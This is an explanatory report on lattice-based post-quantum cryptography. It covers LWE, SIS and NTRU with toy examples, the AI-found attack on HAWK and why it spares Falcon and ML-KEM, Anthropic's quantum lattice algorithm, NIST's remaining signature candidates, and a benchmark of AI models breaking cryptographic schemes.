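ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which starts from ordinary simultaneous equations. For example, the equations 14x + 33y = 92 and 52x + 7y = 0, where only the remainder after division by 97 counts, have the solution x = 2 and y = −1. LWE adds a small random error to each right-hand side. If the errors are 1 and −1, the right-hand sides become 93 and 96, because −1 counts as 96. Solving the new equations exactly gives x = 69 and y = 0, which doesn't help to find 2 and −1.

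The unknowns are the secret key, and the coefficients and slightly wrong right-hand sides are the public key. With two unknowns, an attacker can try all the small values. But the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

A related problem, short integer solutions (SIS), is to find small whole numbers, not all zero, that make a sum equal zero. For 14x + 33y + 30z, again modulo 97, one answer is (2, 3, −1), because 28 + 99 − 30 = 97 ≡ 0. Forging an ML-DSA signature means solving a similar problem, but the equation also involves a hash of the message. *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that NIST's standard for ML-DSA describes this problem as "a nonstandard variant".

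Both problems are about short vectors in lattices. The solutions to a SIS equation form a lattice, and an attacker can turn an LWE key into a lattice where the secret and the errors together make up an unusually short vector. To save space, ML-KEM and ML-DSA use polynomials with 256 coefficients instead of single numbers. The resulting lattices are module lattices, and so is HAWK's.

Falcon uses an older idea, NTRU. The owner picks two polynomials f and g with small coefficients and publishes only their ratio h = g/f, modulo 12,289. If f = 5, g = 2 and the modulus is again 97, the ratio is 78, because 5 × 78 = 390, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 97. An attacker who sees 78 has to find the small numbers that produced it. The pairs (u, v) for which 78u and v leave the same remainder form a lattice, and its shortest vectors are (5, 2) and (−5, −2).

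| | HAWK-512 | Falcon-512 | ML-KEM-512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for multiplying polynomials | X^512 = −1 | X^512 = −1 | X^256 = −1 |
| Arithmetic | ordinary whole numbers | modulo 12,289 | modulo 3,329 |
| Public key | inner products of the secret basis | the ratio g/f | coefficients and inexact right-hand sides |
| What everybody knows | the lattice, but not which way it is turned | the lattice and its position | the lattice and its position |
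| What the attacker has to find | the rotation | a short basis | one very short vector |

The last two rows show how the lattice isomorphism problem (LIP) differs from the others. HAWK uses the simplest lattice there is, and the key's owner hides only the lattice's orientation. An attacker on Falcon or ML-KEM sees a random-looking lattice in its actual orientation, but its short vectors are hard to find.

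### Why the attack fails against Falcon

Falcon-512 uses the same number field as HAWK-512, so the flip from X to −X that the July attack exploits exists there too. In an appendix, Straznickas and Weis give two independent reasons why this does not help an attacker.

Falcon, unlike HAWK, does not publish the inner products of its secret basis. In the toy example, the owner can complete the basis that starts with (5,2) by adding (−6,17), since 5 × 17 + 2 × 6 = 97. The inner products are then 29, 4 and 325. But (5,2) and (−1,19) form a basis of the same lattice, with the same public key, 78, and their inner products are 29, 33 and 362. Someone who knows only the public key, which is a ratio, cannot tell which set of inner products to use. The attack on HAWK gets half of its conditions from the inner products. Without those conditions, an attacker against Falcon-512 is left with a lattice of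 1,024 dimensions, no smaller than Falcon's own.

If an attacker chooses a basis of Falcon's lattice and computes its inner products, the resulting table describes that basis and contains no information about the owner's.

The other reason has to do with scale. The equation behind a HAWK key is fG − gF = 1, while Falcon's has the modulus q in place of 1. On HAWK's grid, the flip is a symmetry that takes lattice points to lattice points. Falcon's lattice generally has no such symmetry. Reversing the second coordinate of (5,2) gives (5,−2), which is not in the toy lattice, because 5 × 78 leaves a remainder of 2 and not −2. If the owner writes this reversal in terms of the secret basis, it sends (x, y) to

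((73x − 204y)/97, (−20x − 73y)/97),

and the attacker, who is looking for whole numbers, has to multiply everything by 97.

The same thing happens at full size, with 12,289 in place of 97. For HAWK, the table that leads to the key is always a shortest vector of the attacker's lattice, but for Falcon the corresponding table is 12,289 times as long. Straznickas and Weis calculate that this is longer than the expected shortest vector of a random lattice of the same density, so lattice reduction would not be expected to single it out. Looking for f and g directly is easier.

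To adapt the HAWK attack to Falcon, an attacker would need another combination of f, g, F and G that, like the target of the HAWK attack, has the same length for every key. In Falcon, F and G are longer than f and g by a factor that grows with q. Any combination whose length does not depend on the size of the secret has to balance the two pairs, and the result is at least about as large as q. The attack on HAWK avoids this obstacle because HAWK's four polynomials are all of similar size. The same reasoning applies to NTRU-type schemes in general.

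The appendix does not discuss ML-DSA or ML-KEM. The first reason applies to them too, since their public keys do not contain the inner products of a secret basis that the attack starts from. The secret in an ML-KEM key is the small solution to a set of inexact equations, not a basis.

This rules out the July attack and close variants of it. Straznickas and Weis also tried several related constructions on Falcon and, "to the best of our effort", found none that helped. Their result is informative because they had a model good enough to find the HAWK attack, but it doesn't prove that no attack exists.

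### SVP is as hard as it was

The July attack contains no faster method for solving the shortest vector problem (SVP). A much faster one would have weakened Falcon, ML-DSA and ML-KEM as well as HAWK. Straznickas and Weis demonstrated the attack on HAWK-256 with a search program that Ziyu Zhao, Jintai Ding and Bo-Yin Yang had released in 2025. A search in a given number of dimensions still takes as long as before, so the estimates for the other three schemes did not change.

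### The same number fields

None of this shows that the other schemes are safe from an unexpected attack. They and HAWK all use power-of-two cyclotomic number fields. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* warned in May 2026, two months before the HAWK attack, that a single method exploiting this shared structure could break all of these schemes.

The HAWK attack makes that worry more concrete. It used a symmetry found in any textbook on these fields to cut the security of a scheme that specialists had studied for four years by about half. The field used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA has the same symmetry and 255 others.

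Structure had also made some relatives of these schemes vulnerable. In 2016 Martin Albrecht, Shi Bai and Léo Ducas attacked NTRU-type schemes by moving the problem into a smaller field. The attack works when the modulus is very large compared with the secret numbers, as in some schemes for computing on encrypted data. Paul Kirchner and Pierre-Alain Fouque later showed that moving to the smaller field gives no advantage at ordinary parameter sizes.

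Also in 2016, Ronald Cramer, Ducas, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev published a quantum algorithm for lattices made up of the multiples of a single element. It finds short vectors, but they can be longer than the shortest by a factor that grows roughly like e^√n. These vectors are too long to break any standardized scheme. Researchers have been trying to improve the algorithm ever since.

In May 2026 Ming-Xing Luo of Southwest Jiaotong University, whose work is unrelated to Hengyi Luo's attack on HAWK, claimed that an extension of the 2016 algorithm would break ML-KEM, Falcon and HAWK with about 1,400 error-corrected qubits. The ML-KEM attack targets an object that depends only on the random coefficients in the public key. Two keys with the same coefficients but different secrets produce the same object, so the attack cannot recover the secret. The Falcon attack starts from an object whose generator,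 12,289, is already public.

Defenders of the standards reply that researchers have studied them for much longer and more widely than HAWK. NTRU dates from the 1990s and LWE from 2005, whereas HAWK's form of LIP was only four years old. Schemes built on NTRU and on LWE also went through all three rounds of NIST's first competition. LWE over module lattices has theoretical support as well. Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé proved in 2015 that anyone who can solve random instances of it can also find fairly short vectors in the hardest lattices of the same kind. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) noted in May, before the attack, that HAWK rested on different assumptions from ML-DSA and FN-DSA.

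The reply is reasonable and gives good grounds for trusting ML-KEM more than HAWK. But years of study can't be converted into a probability that a scheme is secure, and Langlois and Stehlé's theorem gives no protection if short vectors are easier to find in all module lattices. Researchers had an example by the end of 2026.

### A failed quantum attack and two results about hardness

Three other results between August and October concern how hard lattice problems are in general, but none changed the security of any scheme.

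In early August, Daniel Simon published what appeared to be a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. In this problem, a quantum computer receives many samples, each a superposition of two numbers that differ by the same hidden amount, and has to find that amount. The numbers are random, so measuring a sample reveals nothing about the difference. Regev had shown in the early 2000s that a good enough solution would also find the shortest vector in lattices where it is much shorter than all the others. An LWE key hides such a vector, so a correct algorithm could have threatened ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

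Simon's paper was not correct. Saarinen tried to formalize it for a machine check and could write out the algorithm but not the proof, in which at least two lemmas appeared to be wrong. Small modifications did not fix it. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry then proved that the algorithm does not solve the problem. Their result covers only Simon's method. As Saarinen told the August workshop, it is still not known whether a quantum computer can solve the dihedral coset problem quickly.

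By contrast, a theorem from OpenAI that Saarinen showed at the same workshop is evidence that lattice problems are hard. The closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. In an approximate version, the task is only to decide whether the nearest point lies within some distance d or farther away than d times a given factor. OpenAI proved, in the proof-checking language Lean, that this version is NP-hard for a factor of N^c, where N is the dimension and c is any fixed number below 1/2. An efficient algorithm for it could therefore be used to solve every problem in the class NP efficiently, which few researchers believe possible.

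The theorem is almost as strong as anyone expects such a result to get, because there is strong evidence that the problem stops being NP-hard at a factor of about √N. The guarantees behind lattice cryptography involve larger factors. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst cases, while a cryptographic scheme needs its randomly generated keys to be hard to break. The theorem therefore makes lattice problems look harder in general but doesn't prove that any scheme is secure.

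Other theoretical evidence of this kind disappeared in October, when AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Theorists had used it to prove that finding the closest lattice vector exactly takes time exponential in the dimension, and had used a stronger version to prove the same for the shortest vector problem (SVP). The proofs are still valid, but they start from a false assumption, so they no longer support these lower bounds.

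The refutation has limited consequences for cryptography. The proofs behind the lower bounds convert logic problems into lattice problems, and an attacker would need to do the reverse. Writing a lattice problem as a logic formula takes many more variables than the lattice has dimensions, so a faster method for 3-SAT does not automatically give a faster method for lattices. Designers also choose key sizes based on how much computation the best known attack requires, not on these lower bounds, and the refutation did not change that amount.

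### The quantum algorithm of 30 November

On 16 November Anthropic sent several cryptographers new results about lattices, and on 30 November it published them in four papers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found the main result.

A new quantum algorithm solves certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of LWE, in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. According to CIRG, the algorithm exploits the kind of algebraic structure that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

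At real key sizes, however, the attack takes vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which already need far more than anyone can perform. CIRG calls its scale "galactic". An invented example shows how an attack can be much faster in theory but much slower in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)^4). At n = 1,024, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^10,000. The new attack becomes faster only when n passes about half a million.

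The algorithm changes how much security larger keys add. Until November, cryptographers believed that scaling up ML-KEM would make it exponentially harder to break, even for a quantum computer. CIRG writes that if the standards "were scaled up in a certain way", their quantum security would grow much more slowly than that.

| | HAWK attack, July 2026 | Module-lattice algorithm, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
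| Needs a large quantum computer | no | yes |
| Growth of running time | exponential, with about half the old exponent | quasi-polynomial |
| Effect at proposed or standard key sizes | about half the bits of security lost | none so far |
| Practical demonstration | recovered HAWK-256 keys | none |

Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and CIRG takes this as meaningful evidence for the schemes that use them. Those schemes are less efficient than the ones that use structured lattices, which include ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

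FN-DSA's position is less clear. CIRG does not list it as affected or unaffected, presumably because it is not yet a standard. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) considers it alongside ML-KEM and ML-DSA and concludes that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

Anthropic still counts ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). But it also said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. That seems right, because researchers had long studied the problems behind the standards without finding this weakness. CIRG expects somebody to improve the algorithm soon, but does not know whether the improvements will ever make real keys easier to break.

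The argument from longer study is therefore only partly right. The standards have so far kept their practical security, as the argument implied they would. But Anthropic found a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which the argument would have led people not to expect for problems this well studied.

### What deployed systems had to do

The HAWK attack required no change to any deployed system, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the attack does not work against the schemes already in use. NIST did not change its plans either. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out how organizations should move from RSA and elliptic curves to the post-quantum standards.

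Many systems were already using lattice schemes by then. Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026) reports that browsers and the default settings of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, already include post-quantum key exchange. Systems that must use government-validated software lag behind. OpenSSL released the lattice schemes ML-KEM and ML-DSA in April 2025, but its validation certificate came 19 months later, and by December 2026 only 23 of the 854 validation records in Hurst's collection covered either scheme.

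The November result did not require anyone to replace ML-KEM or ML-DSA. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's research and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It told organizations to move to those standards faster. A day earlier, three US agencies had said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they did not say which, according to Bureaucracy Times.

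CIRG favours moving quickly to lattice schemes even though their foundations have just become a little less certain. Its reason is that delay would leave people with RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new algorithm needs. Even someone who now trusts ML-KEM less should prefer it to a scheme that Shor's algorithm is known to break.

CIRG also recommends choosing the highest security level that an application can support. After the July attack, HAWK-512 no longer met any of NIST's security categories, while HAWK-1024 still met the lowest. An attack that halved ML-KEM's security would likewise do much less harm to someone using the largest keys. The US National Security Agency already requires the largest parameter sets, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, for national security systems.

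Another recommendation is to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. Many systems already pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. The pairing protects them if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, the kind of attack HAWK suffered. It would not protect them from a practical version of the November algorithm, because anyone with a quantum computer able to run it could also break the elliptic curve. Protection against that algorithm requires a second scheme that is also post-quantum and does not use structured lattices.

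Few schemes that don't use lattices are ready. SLH-DSA is available for signatures, but its signatures take up 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA. The only key-exchange standard NIST has finished, ML-KEM, uses lattices. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which does not, as a backup and expected to have a draft standard within about a year, but in October 2026 it still listed the standard as under development. CIRG strongly recommends that NIST and other standards bodies prioritize more schemes of diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency".

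## What happens to the eight candidates that remain?

None of the eight schemes left in NIST's competition uses lattices. Four rely on systems of quadratic equations, three on proofs that the signer knows a secret, and one on maps between elliptic curves. Several have smaller signatures than HAWK. But HAWK combined small keys and signatures with fast signing and simple whole-number arithmetic, and the candidates that come closest to that combination are the ones NIST trusts least so far.

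### Oil and vinegar

UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA are versions of a scheme from the late 1990s called Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar. The public key is a list of quadratic polynomials. A signature is a point where their values match the hash of the message.

A small example uses the single polynomial 2x² + xy − y². The signer knows a secret direction, (1,2), and the polynomial equals zero at every multiple of it. To sign a message whose hash is 20, the signer picks a random starting point, say (1,0), and adds c copies of (1,2). When the new point is put into the polynomial, the c² terms cancel, leaving 2 + 6c. This equals 20 when c = 3, so the signature is (4,6). Anyone can check that 32 + 24 − 36 = 20. (Real schemes use a finite number system in which division never produces fractions.) A forger who doesn't know the secret direction has to solve a quadratic equation instead of a linear one, and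 this is easy for one equation but very hard for 64 at once.

The owner of a UOV key needs 64 secret directions to solve 64 equations this way, which makes the public key large. At category 1, a UOV signature is only 96 bytes, but even a compressed public key is about 66 kilobytes.

The other three schemes are designed to have smaller public keys. Beullens, Campos and colleagues explain in MAYO's third-round specification that they use fewer secret directions, which are harder to find and so allow smaller parameters. The MAYO2 parameter set has 13 secret directions, which give the signer only 13 unknowns for 64 equations, so MAYO combines five copies of the system to get 65 unknowns. The public key shrinks to 2,928 bytes, but the signature grows to 239 bytes because it contains five points instead of one.

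QR-UOV and SNOVA build the equations from algebraic structures that take less space to write down. QR-UOV's keys are roughly 15% to 50% of the size of UOV's, according to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026). SNOVA compresses its keys the most.

### Proving knowledge of a secret

MQOM, SDitH and FAEST use MPC-in-the-head (MPC stands for multi-party computation). The signer splits the secret into shares and simulates several parties computing with them. The signer then commits to the intermediate results and reveals just enough for a verifier to check that the computation was done correctly, without giving away the secret.

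In MQOM, the secret is a solution to a random system of quadratic equations with no hidden directions. SDitH uses syndrome decoding, the problem of correcting errors in a random code, which researchers have studied since the 1970s. A FAEST secret key is an AES key, and the public key is one input and its encryption under that key. Because FAEST relies on AES, NIST's candidate page lists it separately as a symmetric-based scheme.

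Project Eleven reports that NIST has more confidence in FAEST's security than in the security of the other two. But all three schemes have signatures measured in kilobytes, because each signature contains a record of the simulated computation. MQOM has the smallest combined key and signature size of the three, though its security proofs are less mature.

### Small signatures from elliptic curves

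SQIsign uses isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves that preserve addition of points. The signer knows a public curve's secret endomorphism ring (the set of maps from the curve to itself that preserve addition) and uses it to construct isogenies that others cannot feasibly find.

An attack in 2022 broke SIKE, an earlier isogeny scheme. SQIsign (2025) explains that schemes like SIKE relied on an easier version of the isogeny problem, and that the attack does not affect the problem behind SQIsign. But isogeny cryptography is still young, and relatively few people can analyze it.

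SQIsign's signatures have also grown, from the 148 bytes praised in summaries from May 2026 to 200 bytes in the version of 1 September, and its keys have grown from 65 to 83 bytes. On similar Intel processors, checking a signature now takes about 2.4 times as many cycles as in the 2025 version, but signing has become slightly faster.

### The nearest substitutes for HAWK

The table compares HAWK-512 with the closest third-round parameter sets, all designed for category 1. The signing times for SQIsign and MAYO assume a processor running at three billion cycles a second. HAWK's signing time is the designers' own measurement from 2022, so only large differences in signing time are meaningful.

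| | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Together (bytes) | Signing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 (withdrawn) | 1,024 | 555 | 1,579 | 0.05 ms |
| SQIsign | 83 | 200 | 283 | about 31 ms |
| MAYO1 | 1,456 | 464 | 1,920 | under 1 ms |
| MAYO2 | 2,928 | 239 | 3,167 | under 1 ms |

SQIsign is much smaller than HAWK but takes roughly 600 times as long to sign. A delay of 31 milliseconds is acceptable on a laptop, but small chips are far slower. By SQIsign's figures for the ARM Cortex-M4, a common embedded processor, signing takes 1.2 billion cycles, or about 12 seconds at 100 million cycles a second. Signing needs 99 kilobytes of working memory and checking a signature needs 37, so the chips with 16 kibibytes of memory that HAWK's designers had in mind could not do either task. Signing is also complex, and as of May nobody had made it run in fully constant time, which would help keep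 attackers from learning the key by measuring how long signing takes.

MAYO1 comes closest to HAWK overall. Its key and signature together take 22% more bytes than HAWK's, and it signs quickly and needs no floating-point arithmetic. However, its short public key is partly a seed, and the full key expands to about 153 kilobytes, more than a small chip can hold at once.

Where bandwidth is the main constraint, SQIsign and MAYO2 would have been better choices than HAWK anyway. Bo Lin points out in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes* (2026), a thread on NIST's mailing list, that some smart-card readers transmit only 9,600 bits a second, in frames of at most 256 bytes. A SQIsign or MAYO2 signature fits in one frame, while a HAWK-512 signature needs three.

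SNOVA could turn out smaller than MAYO. *NIST Narrows the Field* reports that after attacks on SNOVA's original parameters, its team proposed a category 1 parameter set whose key and signature are both smaller than Falcon's. But NIST wrote in May that SNOVA had not yet "reached a stable form".

Other compact lattice signatures exist outside the competition. John Mattsson named NTWE, Mitaka, HAETAE and SOLMEA in the same mailing-list thread. NIST stopped accepting submissions in 2023, so none of them can simply take HAWK's place.

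### Attacks on the multivariate schemes

UOV and MAYO, also third-round candidates, have lost security too. In 2025 Lars Ran found the "wedge attack", which recovers the secret directions of UOV-type keys in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Ran's *Wedges, Oil, and Vinegar* (2026) puts the loss at 4, 11 and 20 bits for three of UOV's four parameter sets and 28 bits for MAYO2. Eurocrypt reviewers reproduced the results.

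SNOVA is the most weakened of the eight. *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* describes an attack that lowers the security of eight of SNOVA's 11 second-round parameter sets. The estimate for one set aimed at category 5 falls from 310 bits to about 181, which is 91 bits below NIST's threshold. HAWK-1024 was 90 bits below the same threshold on the cautious estimate. NIST still kept SNOVA in the competition, reasoning that nobody had broken the underlying UOV construction and that each scheme still had unbroken parameters.

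MAYO's repair shows that an attack of this kind need not end a candidacy. The wedge attack reduced the work needed to break MAYO2 to 2^112, below the target of 2^143. Beullens and colleagues argue that even this figure overstates the danger, because the attack requires 2^49 large steps that must run one after another. At 0.02 milliseconds per step, it would take 357 years, however many machines the attacker had. They still changed the parameters. The new MAYO2 is faster, with a 28% longer signature and a 40% smaller public key. HAWK could not make a similar change because its next available size more than doubled both the key and the signature.

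Researchers have reported several further results since May:

- Hiroki Furue and Yasuhiko Ikematsu had announced a stronger attack on UOV and SNOVA in February, in *Key Recovery Attacks on UOV Using p^ℓ-truncated Polynomial Rings* (Furue and Ikematsu, 2026). The cryptographer Thom Wiggers, who tracks the candidates, lowered the estimates for three UOV sets to about 128, 182 and 223 bits, which are 15, 25 and 49 bits below NIST's thresholds. On 17 June, Furue told pqc-forum, NIST's mailing list, that they had withdrawn a complexity analysis. The February estimates are therefore less certain than they were, but the losses that Ran measured do not depend on that work.
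- The same two researchers later published *Extending the Applicability of Algebraic Key Recovery Attacks* (Ikematsu and Furue, 2026), which continues this line of attack on UOV. Both also co-designed QR-UOV, the one multivariate scheme that the wedge attack and its extensions had not weakened by May.
- Ding, Li and Tao (2026), in *Revisiting the Wedge Attack on UOV problem*, extended the wedge attack to number systems of every characteristic, including those where 1 + 1 is not 0, and applied it to SNOVA. Jintai Ding and Peigen Li are on SNOVA's own team. They give no new security level in their summary, but the extension matters because SNOVA's team had proposed moving to odd characteristic to escape the original attack.
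- Days before the August deadline for third-round changes, Ran and Simon-Philipp Merz privately warned MAYO's designers of a new attack on UOV-type keys that applies more widely than the wedge attack. The designers had planned to use 82 variables for MAYO2 and raised the number to 86 to keep the cost above 2^143. This added only ten bytes to the signature. They did not yet know the details, so their security analysis leaves the attack out.
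- Also in August, someone privately told MAYO's designers about better claw-finding attacks. In such an attack, a forger computes the values of many possible signatures and the hashes of many messages until a pair matches. The designers responded by adding terms to the equations that change with each message, so that values computed for one message are useless for another. The idea dates from the original UOV paper of 1999 and has almost no effect on MAYO's speed.

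None of these accounts credits an AI model, although MAYO's designers do not say who found the August improvement or how. No comparable attack on SQIsign, FAEST, MQOM or SDitH seems to have become public since May. That is only mildly reassuring, because AI-assisted cryptanalysis is so recent. The Hacker News describes a benchmark in which five AI models each broke six to 12 full-strength cryptographic schemes.

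### NIST's timetable

NIST appears to have made no public comment on HAWK's withdrawal apart from the note on its candidate page. It has not announced a replacement or a change of schedule, so the plan from May still stands. The third round should end around mid-2028, and NIST will hold its next conference in or near Gaithersburg, Maryland, in the late spring or early summer of 2027.

The multivariate schemes will probably take longer. NIST wrote in IR 8610, its May report, that it "is unlikely to standardize them without a further round of evaluation". Mattsson inferred from this on the mailing list that NIST was mainly considering the MPC-in-the-head schemes for standardization straight after the third round, if researchers could check their complicated designs and proofs in time. *NIST Narrows the Field* estimated that final standards would arrive between 2028 and 2030, even on an optimistic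 schedule.

HAWK's withdrawal does not speed up the other eight candidates. The schemes likely to finish first have large signatures, and most schemes with small signatures need another round. SQIsign has small signatures and does not need another round, but NIST had the same doubts about its new assumptions as about HAWK's.

### Does losing HAWK reduce diversity?

HAWK was the only candidate that did not serve NIST's goal of diversifying beyond structured lattices. *NIST Narrows the Field* observed in May that HAWK was the only scheme NIST could lose without making the portfolio less diverse. NIST had kept HAWK for its performance rather than its security assumptions, which supports this view.

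HAWK's lattice problem differed from those behind ML-DSA and Falcon, so an attack on either scheme would not automatically have broken HAWK. By the same article's count, the nine candidates relied on six separate assumptions, and five remain without HAWK's. But a much faster way to find short lattice vectors would have weakened all three schemes, which made HAWK a poor backup against the failure NIST was most worried about.

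The eight remaining schemes also overlap, because five of them depend on quadratic equations being hard to solve. Four of the five are forms of UOV, and Ran and Merz's attack shows how one discovery can threaten several UOV schemes together. The fifth, MQOM, does not share UOV's hidden directions, but a large enough advance in solving quadratic equations could damage all five. The other three, SDitH, FAEST and SQIsign, rely on error-correcting codes, AES and isogenies respectively.

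*Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Moody, Alagic et al., 2026) makes clear that any scheme NIST chooses will supplement its existing signature standards. FAEST or SDitH could join SLH-DSA as an alternative to lattices for people who can accept signatures of several kilobytes. Small devices would have gained most from HAWK. Their non-lattice options are still SQIsign, which signs slowly, and a multivariate family whose parameters were changing as late as August.

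## How much should years of expert review count now?

Nobody knows how to prove a public-key scheme secure without assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. People consider such an assumption probably sound because capable researchers have tried to break the scheme and failed. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

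How much trust expert review justifies depends on how many people tried to break the scheme, how hard they worked and how much their methods differed. A hundred people using the same method can all miss an attack that one person using another method would find. As far as anyone knows, every earlier reduction of the problem behind HAWK's keys used the same symmetry, complex conjugation. Their failure to produce a break was therefore little evidence of security against attacks that use a different symmetry.

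Years are a crude measure of expert review, and the figure usually given for HAWK is too low. Anthropic wrote in July that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. But the designers presented HAWK in December 2022, according to Saarinen's timeline, and NIST accepted it in July 2023. By June 2026, when Anthropic told the designers about the attack, HAWK had been public for three and a half years and in the competition for almost three.

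### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that designers publish 1,000 new schemes and that 200 of them have a serious flaw. Reviewers study all 1,000 and catch 70% of the flawed ones. That eliminates 140 schemes and leaves 60 flawed ones among the 860 survivors, so a surviving scheme has about a 7% chance of being flawed.

If reviewers catch only 40% of the flawed schemes, 120 flawed schemes survive, and the chance that a surviving scheme is flawed is about 13%. An AI search that catches half of those 120 brings the chance back to 7%.

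| | Flawed | Sound | Chance that a survivor is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Reviewers catch 70% | 60 | 800 | 7% |
| Reviewers catch 40% | 120 | 800 | 13% |
| Reviewers catch 40%, then AI catches half the rest | 60 | 800 | 7% |

The HAWK attack is a reason to think reviewers catch fewer flaws than people had assumed, at least in young schemes with few specialists. But one missed flaw isn't enough to determine whether reviewers catch 70% of flaws or 40%.

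The last row is also more demanding than it looks, because the AI has to catch half of the flaws that people missed, which are presumably harder to find. A model that repeats the reviewers' methods would catch fewer of them.

### How past candidates fared

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) collects 183 candidates from four earlier NIST competitions, covering block ciphers, hash functions, encryption for small devices and post-quantum schemes. NIST eliminated 154 of them in the first two rounds. By the paper's lists, 49 of those 154 (32%) have a known attack that somebody can actually run, compared with only two of the 29 that got further (7%), Rainbow and SIKE. The collection leaves out every winner except AES, so the true share of late failures is probably a little lower.

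By this measure, two rounds of public review are a good filter. But the measure would not count HAWK-512 as a failure, because nobody can run the July attack on it. Review has been worse at catching schemes that are weaker than claimed but still impractical to break. Of the nine signature schemes that NIST kept in May 2026, published attacks have lowered the estimated security of at least four: HAWK, UOV, MAYO and SNOVA.

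There is no comparable figure for all 40 schemes that entered the signature competition in 2023. NIST took 15 of them into the second round, where two merged to make 14, and dropped the other 25. Those 25 can't all be counted as broken, because NIST also considered speed, size and the maturity of the analysis, and Alagic and colleagues mainly explain why NIST selected schemes, not why it rejected others. Of the nine teams whose schemes reached the third round, only HAWK's has withdrawn.

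People found both of the late failures in 2022. Rainbow, a 2005 layered version of UOV, was one of three signature finalists in NIST's first post-quantum competition. In February 2022, Ward Beullens, one of MAYO's designers, showed how to recover a key for Rainbow's smallest parameters in about a weekend on a laptop. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a key-exchange scheme that NIST had moved into a fourth round only weeks earlier. Their attack used a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

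| | Idea first published | Stage reached | Found by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2005 | finalist | one researcher | smallest keys broken in a weekend on a laptop |
| SIKE | 2011 | fourth round | two researchers | smallest keys broken in about an hour |
| HAWK | 2022 | third round | an AI model and its operator | about half the bits of security lost |

Rainbow and SIKE had been public for much longer than HAWK and were broken much more completely, so long review was no guarantee of security even before AI. SIKE and HAWK were also broken in similar ways, with existing tools that nobody had applied to them. A model that has read most of the mathematical literature may be especially good at finding such tools because it isn't limited to one field.

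### What AI models break

Fluri and colleagues, a team of eight that includes three Anthropic employees, built their collection to test AI models. They added eight schemes from elsewhere, for a total of 191, and gave models the source code and documentation for each. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the requests that the rules allow. The model has two hours to write an attack script, which must then work against fresh keys, so nobody has to judge whether the attack looks convincing. If guessing would succeed half the time, the script must succeed in at least 17 of 20 trials.

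Researchers had already published a fast attack on 49 of the schemes. The other 142 had only slower published attacks or none, so the models also received three weakened versions of each, with smaller keys or fewer rounds. The table shows the share of tasks a model solved in at least one of two attempts.

| | Known fast attack | Weakened, easiest | Weakened, hardest | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
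| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

Most of the breaks in the last column exploited programming errors rather than flaws in the designs. The five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength, ten of them through errors in the designers' reference code, and a correct program would resist those attacks. Two more schemes had specifications that left out a necessary precaution. Only SpoC and KINDI had a flaw in the design itself, and as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before.

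SpoC encrypts data on small devices and protects it against tampering. When there is nothing to encrypt, its 128-bit version skips the scrambling step that should come first. An attacker who requests two encryptions, one of an empty message and one of a single block, learns the entire internal state as it was after one scrambling step. Anyone can run that step backwards to get the earlier state, which contains the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found this attack.

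KINDI is a scheme for agreeing on encryption keys. Such schemes usually detect altered ciphertexts by encrypting the decrypted message again and comparing the result with the ciphertext received. KINDI omits this check to save time, relying on an incorrect proof that no two ciphertexts could produce the same shared key. Small changes to a ciphertext can leave the shared key unchanged, and Mythos 5 used this to work out the secret key.

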